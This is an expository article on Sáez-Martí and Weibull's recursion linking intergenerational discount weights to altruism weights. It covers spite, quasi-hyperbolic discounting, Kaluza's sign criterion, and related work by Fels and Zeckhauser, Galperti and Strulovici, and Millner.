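# Sáez-Martí and Weibull on Discounting and Altruism Toward Future Decision-Makers

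## The question: caring about descendants' consumption or about their welfare

Discounting, in economics, means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Across generations, the present generation counts its children's consumption for less than its own, and its grandchildren's for less again. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2005), in *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers*, asked whether a generation that discounts this way can care about its descendants' welfare as those descendants judge it. They found that it can under many of the discount schemes economists use, but not under some, where the generation would prefer, other things equal, some descendant to be worse off.

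The question only makes sense if a generation's consumption utility differs from its welfare. Consumption utility, u, is what a generation gains from its own consumption. Welfare, U, is its total utility, which also includes whatever it gains from caring about later generations. Suppose a woman leaves a forest to her daughter, who could sell the timber and live well but keeps the trees for her own son. The daughter's consumption utility is lower than if she had sold the timber, but her welfare may well be higher because she cares what happens to him.

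How the woman should count her daughter's choice depends on what kind of altruist she is. A paternalistic altruist values only what her descendants consume, so she sees the daughter's restraint only as a loss to weigh against the grandson's gain. A pure altruist also counts the satisfaction the daughter takes in her son's prospects. Millner (2016) makes the same distinction in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, where pure altruists care about the total wellbeing of future generations and not just their consumption utility. The argument for pure altruism is that a pure altruist defers to the people she means to benefit. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) write in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* that a truly altruistic generation would "let other generations evaluate their own welfares". If those generations are also altruists, their evaluations should include their altruism.

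Fels and Zeckhauser concede that all utility originally comes from consumption. If nobody consumed anything, nobody could take pleasure in anyone else's welfare. So it must be possible to translate a statement about welfare into one about consumption, and they propose using each to check the other. If a concern for welfare looks reasonable but implies absurd weights on consumption, it is worth reconsidering.

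### Two descriptions of one generation's preferences

Number the generations 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting with the one that is deciding now. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, the working paper behind the 2005 article, write its preferences in two ways. The first adds up consumption utilities:

U₀ = u₀ + f(1)u₁ + f(2)u₂ + f(3)u₃ + …

or, more compactly, U₀ = Σ f(t)uₜ with f(0) = 1. The number f(t) is the discount weight, the weight that a generation gives to the consumption utility of the generation t steps later. The second description keeps the generation's own consumption utility but replaces everybody else's with their welfare:

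U₀ = u₀ + f\*(1)U₁ + f\*(2)U₂ + f\*(3)U₃ + …

that is, U₀ = u₀ + Σ f\*(t)Uₜ, with the sum starting at t = 1. Here f\*(t) is the altruism weight, the weight that a generation gives directly to the welfare of the generation t steps later. Every generation uses the same weights, counted from its own position in the line, and every generation looks only forward.

On the page the two formulas differ by little more than a few capital letters. Three generations are enough to show how much the capitals matter. Let a parent put an altruism weight of 0.4 on the child's welfare and 0.16 on the grandchild's, and let the line end with the grandchild. The grandchild has no one to care about, so U₂ = u₂. The child stands one step from the grandchild and so gives it 0.4: U₁ = u₁ + 0.4u₂. Put both into the parent's welfare:

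U₀ = u₀ + 0.4(u₁ + 0.4u₂) + 0.16u₂ = u₀ + 0.4u₁ + 0.32u₂

The grandchild's consumption has a discount weight of 0.32, twice the altruism weight. Half of it is the parent's direct concern for the grandchild, 0.16. The other half, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, comes from the parent's concern for the child, who is better off when the grandchild is. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, an earlier version of the same study, write the rule for the grandchild as f(2) = f\*(2) + f\*(1)². More distant descendants affect the parent through more of these indirect routes, and one equation covers all of them.

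The parent in the example is a direct altruist, meaning she gives weight to the welfare of every later generation. An indirect altruist gives weight only to the next generation's welfare, which in turn depends on the welfare of later generations. If the parent gave a weight of 0.4 to her child's welfare and no direct weight to her grandchild's, she would still give the grandchild's consumption a weight of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4).

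Fels and Zeckhauser remark that altruism would have a much greater effect on policies such as curbing greenhouse gases if it took in other generations' total utilities. The example supports them in one sense, since the weights 0.4 and 0.16 give the grandchild's consumption a total weight of 0.16 when applied to consumption and 0.32 when applied to welfare. But that comparison holds the numbers fixed while changing what they multiply. From a parent's choices we can infer only the final weights on consumption, 1, 0.4 and 0.32, and both descriptions fit those choices equally well. For somebody who already knows how a generation trades its own consumption against its grandchildren's, the second formula adds an account of the attitude that the behavior implies, but no new information about the behavior itself.

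A parent's altruism weight on a grandchild can be negative. Suppose a parent gives the child's consumption a weight of 0.4 and the grandchild's only 0.1. The child also gives the grandchild's consumption a weight of 0.4, so the parent's concern for the child's welfare already contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The parent's own altruism weight on the grandchild must then be 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call a negative weight spite. The word may seem too strong, because this parent would still be pleased to see the grandchild given something for free. But the parent would also gain if the grandchild lost one unit of consumption utility and the child received 0.4 units. The child's welfare would stay the same, while the parent, whose own consumption has not changed, would gain 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06. In this model, pure altruism means that no altruism weight is negative.

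Most economic models use the first formula and never mention anyone's future welfare. Sáez-Martí and Weibull say that a person who maximizes such a sum appears to suffer from "second-order myopia". (First-order myopia would be ignoring future consumption altogether.) She cares about what she will consume later but seems to forget that she will be looking forward then too. The conversion between the two sets of weights is meant to settle whether she really has forgotten. The parent who uses the weights 1, 0.4 and 0.32 looks myopic in this sense but acts exactly like the parent who cares about everyone's welfare.

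### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Two families of discount weights matter most for the question. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor δ at every step, giving 1, δ, δ², δ³, and so on. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also multiplies every weight after the present by β, giving 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on. The 2002 working papers use the term "quasi-exponential" for this second family. With δ = 0.96 and β = 0.5, the weights are as follows.

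| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

In the second row, generation 0 cares about half as much for its children's consumption as for its own, but gives nearly equal weight to the consumption of its children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The parent's weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32 also have this form, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

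Because of the extra drop, generations 0 and 1 disagree about how much generation 2's consumption utility should count relative to generation 1's. Generation 0 values a unit for generation 2 at 0.96 of a unit for generation 1, since both weights contain β and it cancels. When generation 1 takes over, it values a unit for generation 2 at only 0.48 of a unit for itself, because β now applies to generation 2's weight but not to its own.

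Suppose a sea wall would take one unit of consumption utility from generation 1 and give generation 2 a gain of 1.5. Generation 0 weighs a loss of 0.48 against a gain of 0.69 and wants the wall built. Generation 1, with preferences of the same form, weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 0.72 and refuses. The two generations disagree in this way about any project that returns between about 1.04 and 2.08 units for each unit generation 1 gives up. This is called time inconsistency, because a later generation rejects the plan that an earlier one made for it. Under exponential discounting they would agree, because both would apply the factor 0.96 and require a return of at least 1.04.

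Preferences that are time-inconsistent in this way can still be altruistic. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β below 1 correspond to altruism weights that are all positive, so a generation can care about the welfare of all its descendants, as those descendants judge it, and still disagree with them about who should pay for the wall.

### How the question arose

The discounted sum came into economics more or less by accident. It is usually traced to Paul Samuelson's 1937 note on the measurement of utility. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson wanted a scale for the strength of a person's preferences, and that watching how someone spreads an income over time was a way to get one. He assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity and stressed that this was arbitrary. Toward the end of the note, he also called it "completely arbitrary"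 to suppose that people maximize such a sum at all. But he did see that, with a constant rate, a person who reconsiders the plan at every moment will go on making the same decisions.

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the formula to successive generations and added the factor β, which originally measured how far a generation favors itself over all the others. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, explains that the result is a game because each generation can decide how much capital to hand on, but its successor then decides afresh what to do with it, so each has to guess how the next will behave. The generations in this setting do not overlap, and Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) describe the bias toward the present as a natural consequence of parents' imperfect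 altruism toward their children.

Three decades later Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same formula to one consumer, whose successive "selves" control spending in turn. This year's self wants to start saving next year, but next year's self will want to put it off again. A consumer who foresees this may want assets that are hard to sell, the "golden eggs" of the title. Laibson also named the formula after the hyperbolic discount functions that experiments on animals and then on people had pointed to. These functions fall steeply at first and then flatten out. The β formula has a similar shape and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential one.

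In 1968 Richard Zeckhauser and Stephen Fels circulated a Harvard discussion paper that began with welfare and derived the weights on consumption. The 2008 article, published long after Fels's death, draws heavily on it. In their model the altruism weights shrink by a constant factor a, giving da, da², da³ and so on. The model also lets a generation's welfare depend on itself, with a weight b. Without that dependence, the discount weights are quasi-hyperbolic, with β = d/(1 + d) and δ = a(1 + d). Setting d = 1 and a = 0.4, as in the three-generation example, gives β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

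Exponential discounting requires β = 1, but no finite d gives that value. Bringing b back does not help, because β reaches 1 only when b = 1, where the expression for welfare divides by zero. Fels and Zeckhauser concluded that caring about total utilities is incompatible with what Phelps and Pollak had called "perfect altruism", meaning that a generation weighs itself against its successor just as it weighs any later generation against the next. Perfect altruism requires β = 1 but allows δ to be less than 1.

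Sáez-Martí and Weibull reached a different conclusion because they allowed the altruism weights to follow any pattern. Exponential discounting then corresponds to indirect altruism, with a weight of δ on the next generation's welfare and zero on that of every later generation. The Fels and Zeckhauser weights can come arbitrarily close to this pattern if a is very small and d very large, but they never match it exactly. The incompatibility therefore comes from assuming that the altruism weights shrink by a constant positive factor, which altruism itself does not require.

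Sáez-Martí and Weibull say in a footnote to the earlier version that they did not know of the 1968 paper when they began, and they credit it with the result for quasi-hyperbolic weights. Laibson had also cited the 1968 paper in a footnote, as a foundation in altruism for the Phelps and Pollak formula. In the revised version, dated February 2002, the new result Sáez-Martí and Weibull claim is the general equation linking any set of discount weights to its altruism weights. The article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2005.

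The "future selves" in the title of the 2002 working paper became "future decision-makers" in the article. The algebra requires only a sequence of decision-makers, each with its own period of consumption and each applying the same weights to the future. These can be generations of a family or country, or one person at successive ages. Fels and Zeckhauser say the same of their model, and give the example of someone considering saving or exercise for long-term well-being.

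The reason for wanting the altruism weights to be non-negative differs between the two readings. For a single person, Sáez-Martí and Weibull say that a rational, forward-looking decision-maker should respect the preferences of her future selves. Between generations, the same demand is moral, and a generation that ignores it may be behaving badly without being mistaken about its own interests.

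## How altruism weights and discount weights determine each other

In the three-generation example, the grandchild's discount weight had two parts: the parent's direct concern, and the concern that reached the grandchild through the child. The same sum works at any distance. Take the welfare formula, U₀ = u₀ + Σ f\*(s)Uₛ, and write out each later generation's welfare in terms of consumption: Uₛ = uₛ + f(1)uₛ₊₁ + f(2)uₛ₊₂ + …. Generation t's consumption utility, uₜ, now turns up in the welfare of every generation from 1 to t. Generation s stands t − s steps before generation t, so it gives uₜ a weight of f(t − s). Generation 0 multiplies that by f\*(s), its own weight on generation s's welfare. Adding up these contributions gives the whole discount weight:

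f(t) = f\*(1)f(t − 1) + f\*(2)f(t − 2) + … + f\*(t)f(0)

or f(t) = Σ f\*(s)f(t − s), with s running from 1 to t. This is a recursion, a rule that computes each term from the earlier ones. Since f(0) = 1, the last term is just f\*(t), and moving the other terms across gives the inverse:

f\*(t) = f(t) − [f\*(1)f(t − 1) + … + f\*(t − 1)f(1)]

The first altruism weight equals the first discount weight, and each later altruism weight can be calculated from the earlier weights and the discount weight for the same period. So every list of discount weights has exactly one matching list of altruism weights, and vice versa. If the altruism weights are all non-negative, so are the discount weights, but positive discount weights can produce negative altruism weights.

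For the great-grandchild, the recursion expands to f(3) = f\*(3) + 2f\*(1)f\*(2) + f\*(1)³. This covers four chains of concern from generation 0 to generation 3. One is direct, one stops at the child, one at the grandchild, and one at both. Each chain's weight is the product of the altruism weights along it, and the discount weight is the sum of the chain weights. A chain to generation t can stop at or skip each of the t − 1 generations in between, so there are 2ᵗ⁻¹ chains.

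### The total weight on the future

Let A be the sum of all the altruism weights, and suppose that none is negative. Chains with a single link contribute A to the discount weights of all later generations taken together. Chains with two links contribute A × A, chains with three contribute A³, and so on. The total weight on the future is therefore

f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … = A + A² + A³ + … = A/(1 − A)

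which is finite only if A is below 1. The 2002 working papers do not give this formula, but it is a direct consequence of their recursion. With altruism weights of 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, A is ⅔ and the total is 2, so a generation counts all its descendants together for twice as much as itself. The total climbs steeply as A approaches 1: it is 9 when A = 0.9 and 99 when A = 0.99.

Fels and Zeckhauser reached the same limit for their family of weights, da, da², da³ and so on. They wanted the weights on consumption to decline with distance. When a generation's welfare does not depend on itself, this requires a(1 + d) < 1, which is equivalent to A < 1 for these weights.

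Keeping A below 1 also ties welfare to consumption. Suppose nobody ever consumes anything, and each generation gives a weight of 0.5 to the next one's welfare. Welfare levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on still satisfy the welfare formula, because each generation's welfare is half of the next one's. Fels and Zeckhauser found a term of this kind in their solution and set it to zero. If A is below 1, such welfare must grow without limit, so assuming that welfare is bounded rules it out. If A is exactly 1, that assumption is not enough, because every generation could have a welfare of 5 without consuming anything.

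Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study the general problem of when utilities that depend on one another are uniquely determined. In the simplest matrix of this kind, the diagonal entry of each row is larger than the combined sizes of the other entries. Here the diagonal entry is 1 and the sizes of the others add up to A.

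### Four patterns of altruism

The table applies the recursion to several sets of weights.

| Pattern | Altruism weights, generations 1 to 4 | Discount weights, generations 1 to 4 | A | Total weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation only, δ = 0.8 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All generations, α = 0.4 | 0.4, 0.16, 0.064, 0.026 | 0.4, 0.32, 0.26, 0.20 | 0.67 | 2 |
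| All generations, α = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 1.2, δ = 0.8 | 0.96, −0.15, 0.02, −0.004 | 0.96, 0.77, 0.61, 0.49 | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| Next two generations, α = 0.6 | 0.6, 0.36, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.72, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.96 | 24 |

If each generation is altruistic only toward the next, with f\*(1) = δ and every other altruism weight zero, then only one chain reaches generation t, the one that passes through every generation in between. Its weight is δᵗ, so discounting is exponential.

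Phelps and Pollak called this pattern "perfect" altruism, but Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, consider it the shallower kind because it involves no direct concern for anyone beyond the next generation. They also argue that such direct concern produces a bias toward the present. A grandmother counts her granddaughter's welfare twice, once through her son and once directly, so she wants him to leave his daughter more than he wants to.

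The recursion gives the same result. Since f\*(2) = f(2) − f(1)², the direct weight on the grandchild is positive exactly when f(2)/f(1) is greater than f(1). This condition holds when α = 0.4, because the grandmother values her granddaughter's consumption 0.8 times as much as her son's, while he values it 0.4 times as much as his own.

**Altruism that shrinks by a constant factor.** Suppose f\*(t) = αᵗ. The links of any chain to generation t add up to t steps, so every chain has the weight αᵗ, however many stops it makes. There are 2ᵗ⁻¹ chains, which gives

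f(t) = 2ᵗ⁻¹αᵗ = ½(2α)ᵗ

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = ½ and δ = 2α.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull single out α = ½ because it is the genetic kinship between one generation and the next. Direct concern then halves with each generation while the number of chains doubles. These effects cancel, so every later generation gets a discount weight of ½, and the total weight on the future is infinite.

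The same recursion appears in probability theory. Suppose someone puts a new bulb in a lamp on day 0 and replaces it whenever it fails. If f\*(t) is the chance that a bulb lasts exactly t days, f(t) is the chance of a replacement on day t. In *A Property of Power Series with Positive Coefficients*, Erdös, Feller and Pollard proved that when the chances f\*(t) add up to 1, f(t) approaches 1 divided by the average lifetime. The theorem excludes cases such as bulbs that can fail only on even-numbered days. The kinship weights correspond to an average lifetime of two days, so the limit is ½.

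The theorem implies that, among generations whose altruism weights add up to 1, those that concentrate on their nearest descendants give more weight to the distant future. If a generation splits its concern equally between children and grandchildren, the average distance is 1.5 generations, and its discount weights approach ⅔. If it puts all its concern on its children, every later generation has a discount weight of 1.

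**Quasi-hyperbolic discounting in general.** For discount weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, the altruism weights are

f\*(t) = β(1 − β)ᵗ⁻¹δᵗ

We can check this by substituting it into the recursion. The indirect terms (s < t) sum to βδᵗ × β[1 + (1 − β) + … + (1 − β)ᵗ⁻²], which equals βδᵗ[1 − (1 − β)ᵗ⁻¹]. Adding f\*(t) gives βδᵗ, as required.

The altruism weights therefore start at βδ and are multiplied by (1 − β)δ at each step. At β = ½, the starting weight and the factor are equal, as in the constant-factor pattern. As β rises toward 1, concern becomes more concentrated on the next generation, and at β = 1 all later generations get zero weight. If β is above 1, the factor is negative and the altruism weights alternate in sign. With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.8, the generation is altruistic toward its children, spiteful toward its grandchildren and slightly altruistic toward its great-grandchildren.

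That reading of β above 1 depends on generations not overlapping and caring only about later generations. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders show in *Future-biased Intergenerational Altruism* that altruism itself can produce a bias toward the future if generations overlap and people care about the well-being of both their immediate ancestors and their immediate descendants. A social planner whose weights look spiteful in this model could therefore represent affectionate families.

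**Altruism that reaches two generations.** Suppose f\*(1) = α, f\*(2) = α², and the other altruism weights are zero. A chain can now move only one or two generations at a time. The numbers of chains to successive generations are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. With α = 0.6, the first four discount weights, starting with the present generation, are 1, 0.6, 0.72 and 0.648.

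The parent gives more weight to the grandchildren's consumption than to the children's, despite caring less about the grandchildren's welfare. The direct weight on the grandchildren is 0.36, and the parent's concern for the children adds another 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for a total of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for the children. The grandchildren's consumption gets more weight whenever α is above ½. So a parent may prefer a gift to go to the grandchildren without caring less about the children.

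Sáez-Martí and Weibull extend the pattern to concern that reaches any number of generations, T. Far enough ahead, each discount weight is a nearly constant fraction of the one before, and that fraction rises with T. With α = 0.4, the fraction is 0.4 for T = 1, about 0.65 for T = 2 and about 0.74 for T = 3. It approaches 0.8 as T grows.

### Testing discount weights for altruism

An economist who starts with a discount function can apply the inverse recursion to check for negative altruism weights. The weight on the grandchild is the easiest to check, because it is negative, which means spite, whenever f(2) is below f(1)².

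Some ordinary-looking discount functions require a negative altruism weight. For example, f(t) = 1/(1 + t²) gives the children a weight of 0.5 and the grandchildren 0.2. The parent's concern for the children already implies a weight of 0.25 for the grandchildren, so the parent's direct weight on the grandchildren has to be −0.05.

A starker failure occurs in growth models where each generation cares only about its own consumption and its children's. If f(1) = 0.8 and all later discount weights are zero, the altruism weights are 0.8, −0.64, 0.51 and so on, with signs alternating forever. Such a parent wants the children to consume, and so does not value their wish to provide for their own children.

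A present bias that starts one period late also fails. Let f(1) = δ and f(2) = βδ², with β below 1. Then f\*(2) = (β − 1)δ², which is negative. With δ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, it is about −0.26.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull point out that changing the length of a period can produce this case. Suppose the extra drop β applies to everything a year or more away. With yearly periods, the drop comes at the first step and the weights are altruistic. With half-yearly periods, it comes at the second step, and the same preferences imply spite toward the self a year ahead.

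A sufficient condition for all the altruism weights to be non-negative is that the discount weights are positive and the ratio f(t)/f(t − 1) never falls as t rises, which means that the discount rate between neighboring generations never increases with distance. The mathematician Ulf Persson proved this for Sáez-Martí and Weibull, and a slightly shorter version of his proof follows.

Write g(t) for the ratio f(t)/f(t − 1). The first altruism weight, f\*(1) = f(1), is positive. Now suppose that all the altruism weights before f\*(t) are non-negative. In the inverse recursion, replace f(t) by g(t)f(t − 1), and each f(t − s) by g(t − s)f(t − s − 1). Since the ratio never falls, g(t − s) is at most g(t). Using g(t) throughout can therefore only make the subtracted terms larger, which gives

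f\*(t) ≥ g(t) × [f(t − 1) − f\*(1)f(t − 2) − … − f\*(t − 1)f(0)]

The recursion for generation t − 1 makes the bracket zero. So f\*(t) is at least zero, and the same argument applies to the next generation. If the ratio strictly rises at every step, all the altruism weights are positive.

Theodor Kaluza proved the same result in 1928, in a form unrelated to altruism. Let F(x) = 1 + f(1)x + f(2)x² + …, and let G(x) = f\*(1)x + f\*(2)x² + …. The recursion is F = 1 + GF, so G = 1 − 1/F. The altruism weights are the coefficients of 1/F with their signs reversed.

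In *On Kaluza's Sign Criterion for Reciprocal Power Series*, Baricz, Vesti and Vuorinen (2010) state the theorem that if the coefficients of F are positive and log-convex, then every coefficient of 1/F after the constant is zero or negative. Log-convex means that the square of each coefficient is at most the product of its two neighbors, or equivalently, that the ratio of each coefficient to the one before it never falls.

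The condition has to hold from the first step. Baricz and colleagues give the example of discount weights 1, 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, where the ratio of successive weights falls from 1 to ½ and then rises at every later step. That drop makes the second altruism weight −½.

Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β up to 1 pass, since the ratio of each weight to the one before is βδ at first and δ from then on. Hyperbolic weights of the form (1 + at)⁻ᵇ, with a and b positive, also pass. Another hyperbolic form, 1/(λ + μt) with f(0) set to 1, passes only if (λ + μ)² is at least λ + 2μ. It fails with λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, because the weight on grandchildren is 0.4, which is less than the square of the weight on children, (2/3)² ≈ 0.44.

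Discount weights can break the condition even when no altruism weight is negative. With altruism that reaches two generations and α = 0.6, the ratio rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and then falls to 0.9. Such sequences are easy to build by choosing positive altruism weights first and computing the discount weights from them, although Baricz and colleagues remark that they are not easy to find and that log-convexity seems close to necessary. For instance, the ratio still falls if small positive altruism weights for all later generations are added to the two-generation pattern.

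**A necessary condition.** The comparison of f(2) with f(1)² extends to any distance. If no altruism weight is negative, then for all s and t

f(s + t) ≥ f(s)f(t)

This follows from counting the chains from generation 0 to generation s + t. Each chain that stops at generation s consists of a chain to s followed by a chain covering t more generations, and these chains together contribute exactly f(s)f(t). The chains that skip generation s can only add to this.

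Dividing by f(s) gives f(s + t)/f(s) ≥ f(t). The left side is the weight generation 0 puts on generation s + t's consumption relative to generation s's, and the right side is the weight generation s puts on it relative to its own. So a pure altruist in this model never wants her descendants to save less for their own descendants than they would choose to, and she may want them to save more, as in the sea wall example.

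A discount function can pass this test and still imply a negative altruism weight. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, with every later generation also at 0.2, satisfy the inequality for every s and t, but f\*(3) = 0.2 − 2(0.5)(0.4) + 0.5³ = −0.075. The inequality applies separately to the chains through the child and the chains through the grandchild, but together they already give the great-grandchild more than 0.2. When a discount function meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, the only way to tell whether it implies altruism is to compute the altruism weights.

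### Weights estimated from American data

Sáez-Martí and Weibull apply their formula to β = 0.55 and δ = 0.96, which Angeletos and colleagues estimated in 2001 from annual US data. The altruism weights are about 0.53 for the next year's welfare, 0.23 for the year after and 0.10 for the third. (The working paper prints the first as 0.52, but 0.55 × 0.96 is 0.528.) The altruism weights for all future years add up to about 0.93, so the total discount weight on future years is 13.2 times the weight on the present year.

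Because β is close to ½, the altruism weights shrink by almost the same factor each period from the start. Sáez-Martí and Weibull wonder whether there is a deeper reason for this, but advise against taking the question too seriously because the estimate probably depends on the length of the period. The quasi-hyperbolic formula has no rule for adjusting β when the period changes. They propose replacing it with (1 + at)⁻ᵇe⁻ᶜᵗ, a mixture of hyperbolic and exponential discounting that gives consistent weights for periods of any length and always passes the test of altruism.

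The period matters even more if 0.53 is read as a parent's concern for a child. The estimate describes how individuals treat their own future, one year at a time. Over 30 years, roughly a generation, it implies a discount weight of 0.55 × 0.96³⁰, or about 0.16. But that is the weight people put on their own consumption 30 years from now, and they may care about their children much more than that, or less.

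## From one generation's altruism to a social discount rate

The conversion between discount weights and altruism weights describes a single generation's preferences. It assumes that later generations have the same preferences, and that a generation's welfare is a weighted sum of its own consumption utility and its descendants' welfare. Either assumption could be wrong. Even if both hold, a government choosing a discount rate may not want to base it entirely on the preferences of people alive now.

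### When welfare is not a weighted sum

Sáez-Martí and Weibull assume the weighted sum. Galperti and Strulovici instead start with a generation that can rank any two plans for its own and its descendants' consumption, and ask which axioms its ranking must satisfy if it is a pure altruist. The generation judges its descendants' welfare by its own preferences, perhaps because it doesn't know theirs or thinks they ought to share its principles.

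The central axiom, pure altruism, applies when two plans give the present generation the same consumption. If every later generation would be indifferent between what the two plans leave it, the present generation must be indifferent between the plans too. Another axiom, intergenerational separability, requires that a grandmother's willingness to trade her son's welfare against her granddaughter's not depend on how well off everyone else is.

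Suppose the son is indifferent between two plans, but his mother prefers one because of what it does for the people after him. Altruism stationarity requires her to prefer the same plan if the son is removed from the line and everyone after him moves one step closer to her.

From these axioms Galperti and Strulovici derive the formula

U₀ = u₀ + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and G is an increasing function that turns a descendant's welfare into satisfaction for generation 0. The factor α is constant because altruism stationarity requires that moving every descendant one generation closer not change how much they count relative to each other. The slope of G must be below (1 − α)/α, which corresponds to the earlier condition that the altruism weights add up to less than 1.

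If G is curved, the weights on consumption depend on how well off people are. The child's consumption utility has a weight of αG′(U₁), where G′ is the slope of G, and the grandchild's has a weight of α²G′(U₂)[1 + G′(U₁)]. With α = 0.4 and a slope of 1 everywhere, these are the familiar 0.4 and 0.32. If instead G flattens as welfare rises, and the child becomes rich enough for the slope at U₁ to fall to 0.5, the child's weight drops to 0.2 and the grandchild's to 0.24. The grandchild's weight drops even though the grandchild is no better off, because the parent now gets less satisfaction from anything that makes the child happier, including the grandchild's good fortune. No fixed list of discount weights describes this parent, so an economist cannot settle whether she is altruistic by running the test for altruism once.

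To get fixed weights, Galperti and Strulovici add an axiom called consumption independence. It requires that a grandmother's trade-off between her own consumption and her son's not depend on what his descendants consume, and that her trade-off between her own consumption and theirs not depend on what he consumes. This makes G a straight line. If its slope is γ, the altruism weights are γα, γα², γα³ and so on, which is the family Fels and Zeckhauser studied. The discounting is therefore quasi-hyperbolic, with β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = α(1 + γ).

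### Present bias and "perfect" altruism

Galperti and Strulovici show that direct altruism leads to present bias as long as the grandmother's welfare rises with the welfare of every later generation. Their argument doesn't require a weighted sum, separability or stationarity. Suppose the son gives up some consumption, and his daughter gets just enough in return to leave the grandmother indifferent. The son thinks the exchange is bad, and the grandmother would have agreed in his place.

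Sáez-Martí and Weibull conclude that time inconsistency between generations should be the norm. If all generations have the same preferences, their plans are consistent only when each cares directly about the next generation and no other later generation. Adding a direct concern for grandchildren is enough to make the plans inconsistent.

Galperti and Strulovici rank exponential discounting, which Phelps and Pollak call "perfect" altruism, below direct altruism because an exponential discounter cares about later descendants only through her child's welfare. Suppose two climate policies leave a grandmother's son equally well off in his own judgment, but every generation after him is better off under the first. If her own consumption is the same under both, she is indifferent between them if she discounts exponentially, but prefers the first if she is a direct altruist.

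This shows that direct altruism extends further into the future, but not that it is stronger. With δ = 0.8, an exponential discounter gives all later consumption a total weight of 4, while a direct altruist with the same δ and β = 0.5 gives it a weight of 2. The two papers' answers do not conflict, because Phelps and Pollak asked how much a generation favors itself, while Galperti and Strulovici ask whose welfare it cares about directly.

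Generations may also care about their ancestors, which the formula rules out. Galperti and Strulovici work out an example with three generations in which children care about parents and grandparents. If concern is equally strong in both directions, with a weight of 0.4 between adjacent generations and 0.16 between those two apart, the parent's weight on the child's consumption rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the weight on the grandchild's rises from 0.32 to 0.38. Feedback through the parent's own welfare doesn't affect these relative weights, because it scales up the weights on all three generations' consumption equally. The increases come from the mutual concern between child and grandchild. A gain for either now raises the other's welfare, and the parent cares about both.

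### When people differ in their altruism

A parent who judges her grandchildren's welfare by her own standards is still somewhat paternalistic. Millner calls this a "mother knows best" attitude and asks what happens if the parent respects that her descendants will disagree with her and with each other.

Suppose half of every generation gives a weight of 0.9 to the next generation's average welfare and the other half gives it a weight of 0.5. Neither half cares directly about later generations. The average weight in each generation is 0.7, so a person in the more altruistic half applies a discount factor of 0.9 to the next generation's consumption utility and a further factor of 0.7 for each generation after that.

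| Discount weights for generations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More altruistic, if everyone agreed with her | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| More altruistic, with disagreement | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Less altruistic, if everyone agreed with her | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Less altruistic, with disagreement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Disagreement pulls both sets of weights toward the average. (The abstract of Millner's paper states the direction the wrong way round, but the formulas are clear.)

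It also makes the test for altruism unreliable. If we apply the inverse recursion to the more altruistic person's weights, her direct weight on her grandchildren is 0.63 − 0.81 = −0.18. This implies that she is spiteful, but she gives nobody's welfare a negative weight. The result is negative because she takes into account that the next generation will, on average, care less about its children than she would in its place. By Millner's own formula, only the less altruistic half of the population is present-biased, although he describes the whole population that way. The more altruistic half discounts less at the first step than at later ones.

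After the first step, everyone's weights shrink by the same factor, 0.7. Millner proves a version of this for people who care directly about any number of later generations. If each person's altruism weights add up to less than 1, everyone's discount rate approaches the same long-run value. This is because people all defer to the same later societies' judgments of their own welfare, however much weight they give to later generations, and the discount rate in those judgments carries over to the weights on consumption. The argument assumes that the mix of views never changes and that each generation averages them in the same way.

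Millner hopes this could help economists agree about climate policy, where a two-percentage-point difference in the utility discount rate can change the recommended carbon tax by an order of magnitude. But people who agree on the long-run rate can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for future generations. The two people in the example agree about how to trade generation 50 against generation 51, but the more altruistic one gives each of those generations 1.8 times as much weight relative to the present as the other does, so she will want to sacrifice correspondingly more for them.

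Millner shows that if people differ in α or γ, neither the individuals nor society as a whole discounts quasi-hyperbolically, even if everyone satisfies the Galperti and Strulovici axioms, including consumption independence.

### Letting the present generation decide

The simplest social planner judges society's good by the present generation's welfare, U₀. Galperti and Strulovici call this the libertarian criterion. They find it easier to defend for direct altruists than for exponential discounters, because direct altruists already consider how each later generation would judge a plan. The usual reason to overrule time-inconsistent people is that they are irrational, but this reason is no longer convincing if the inconsistency comes from altruism.

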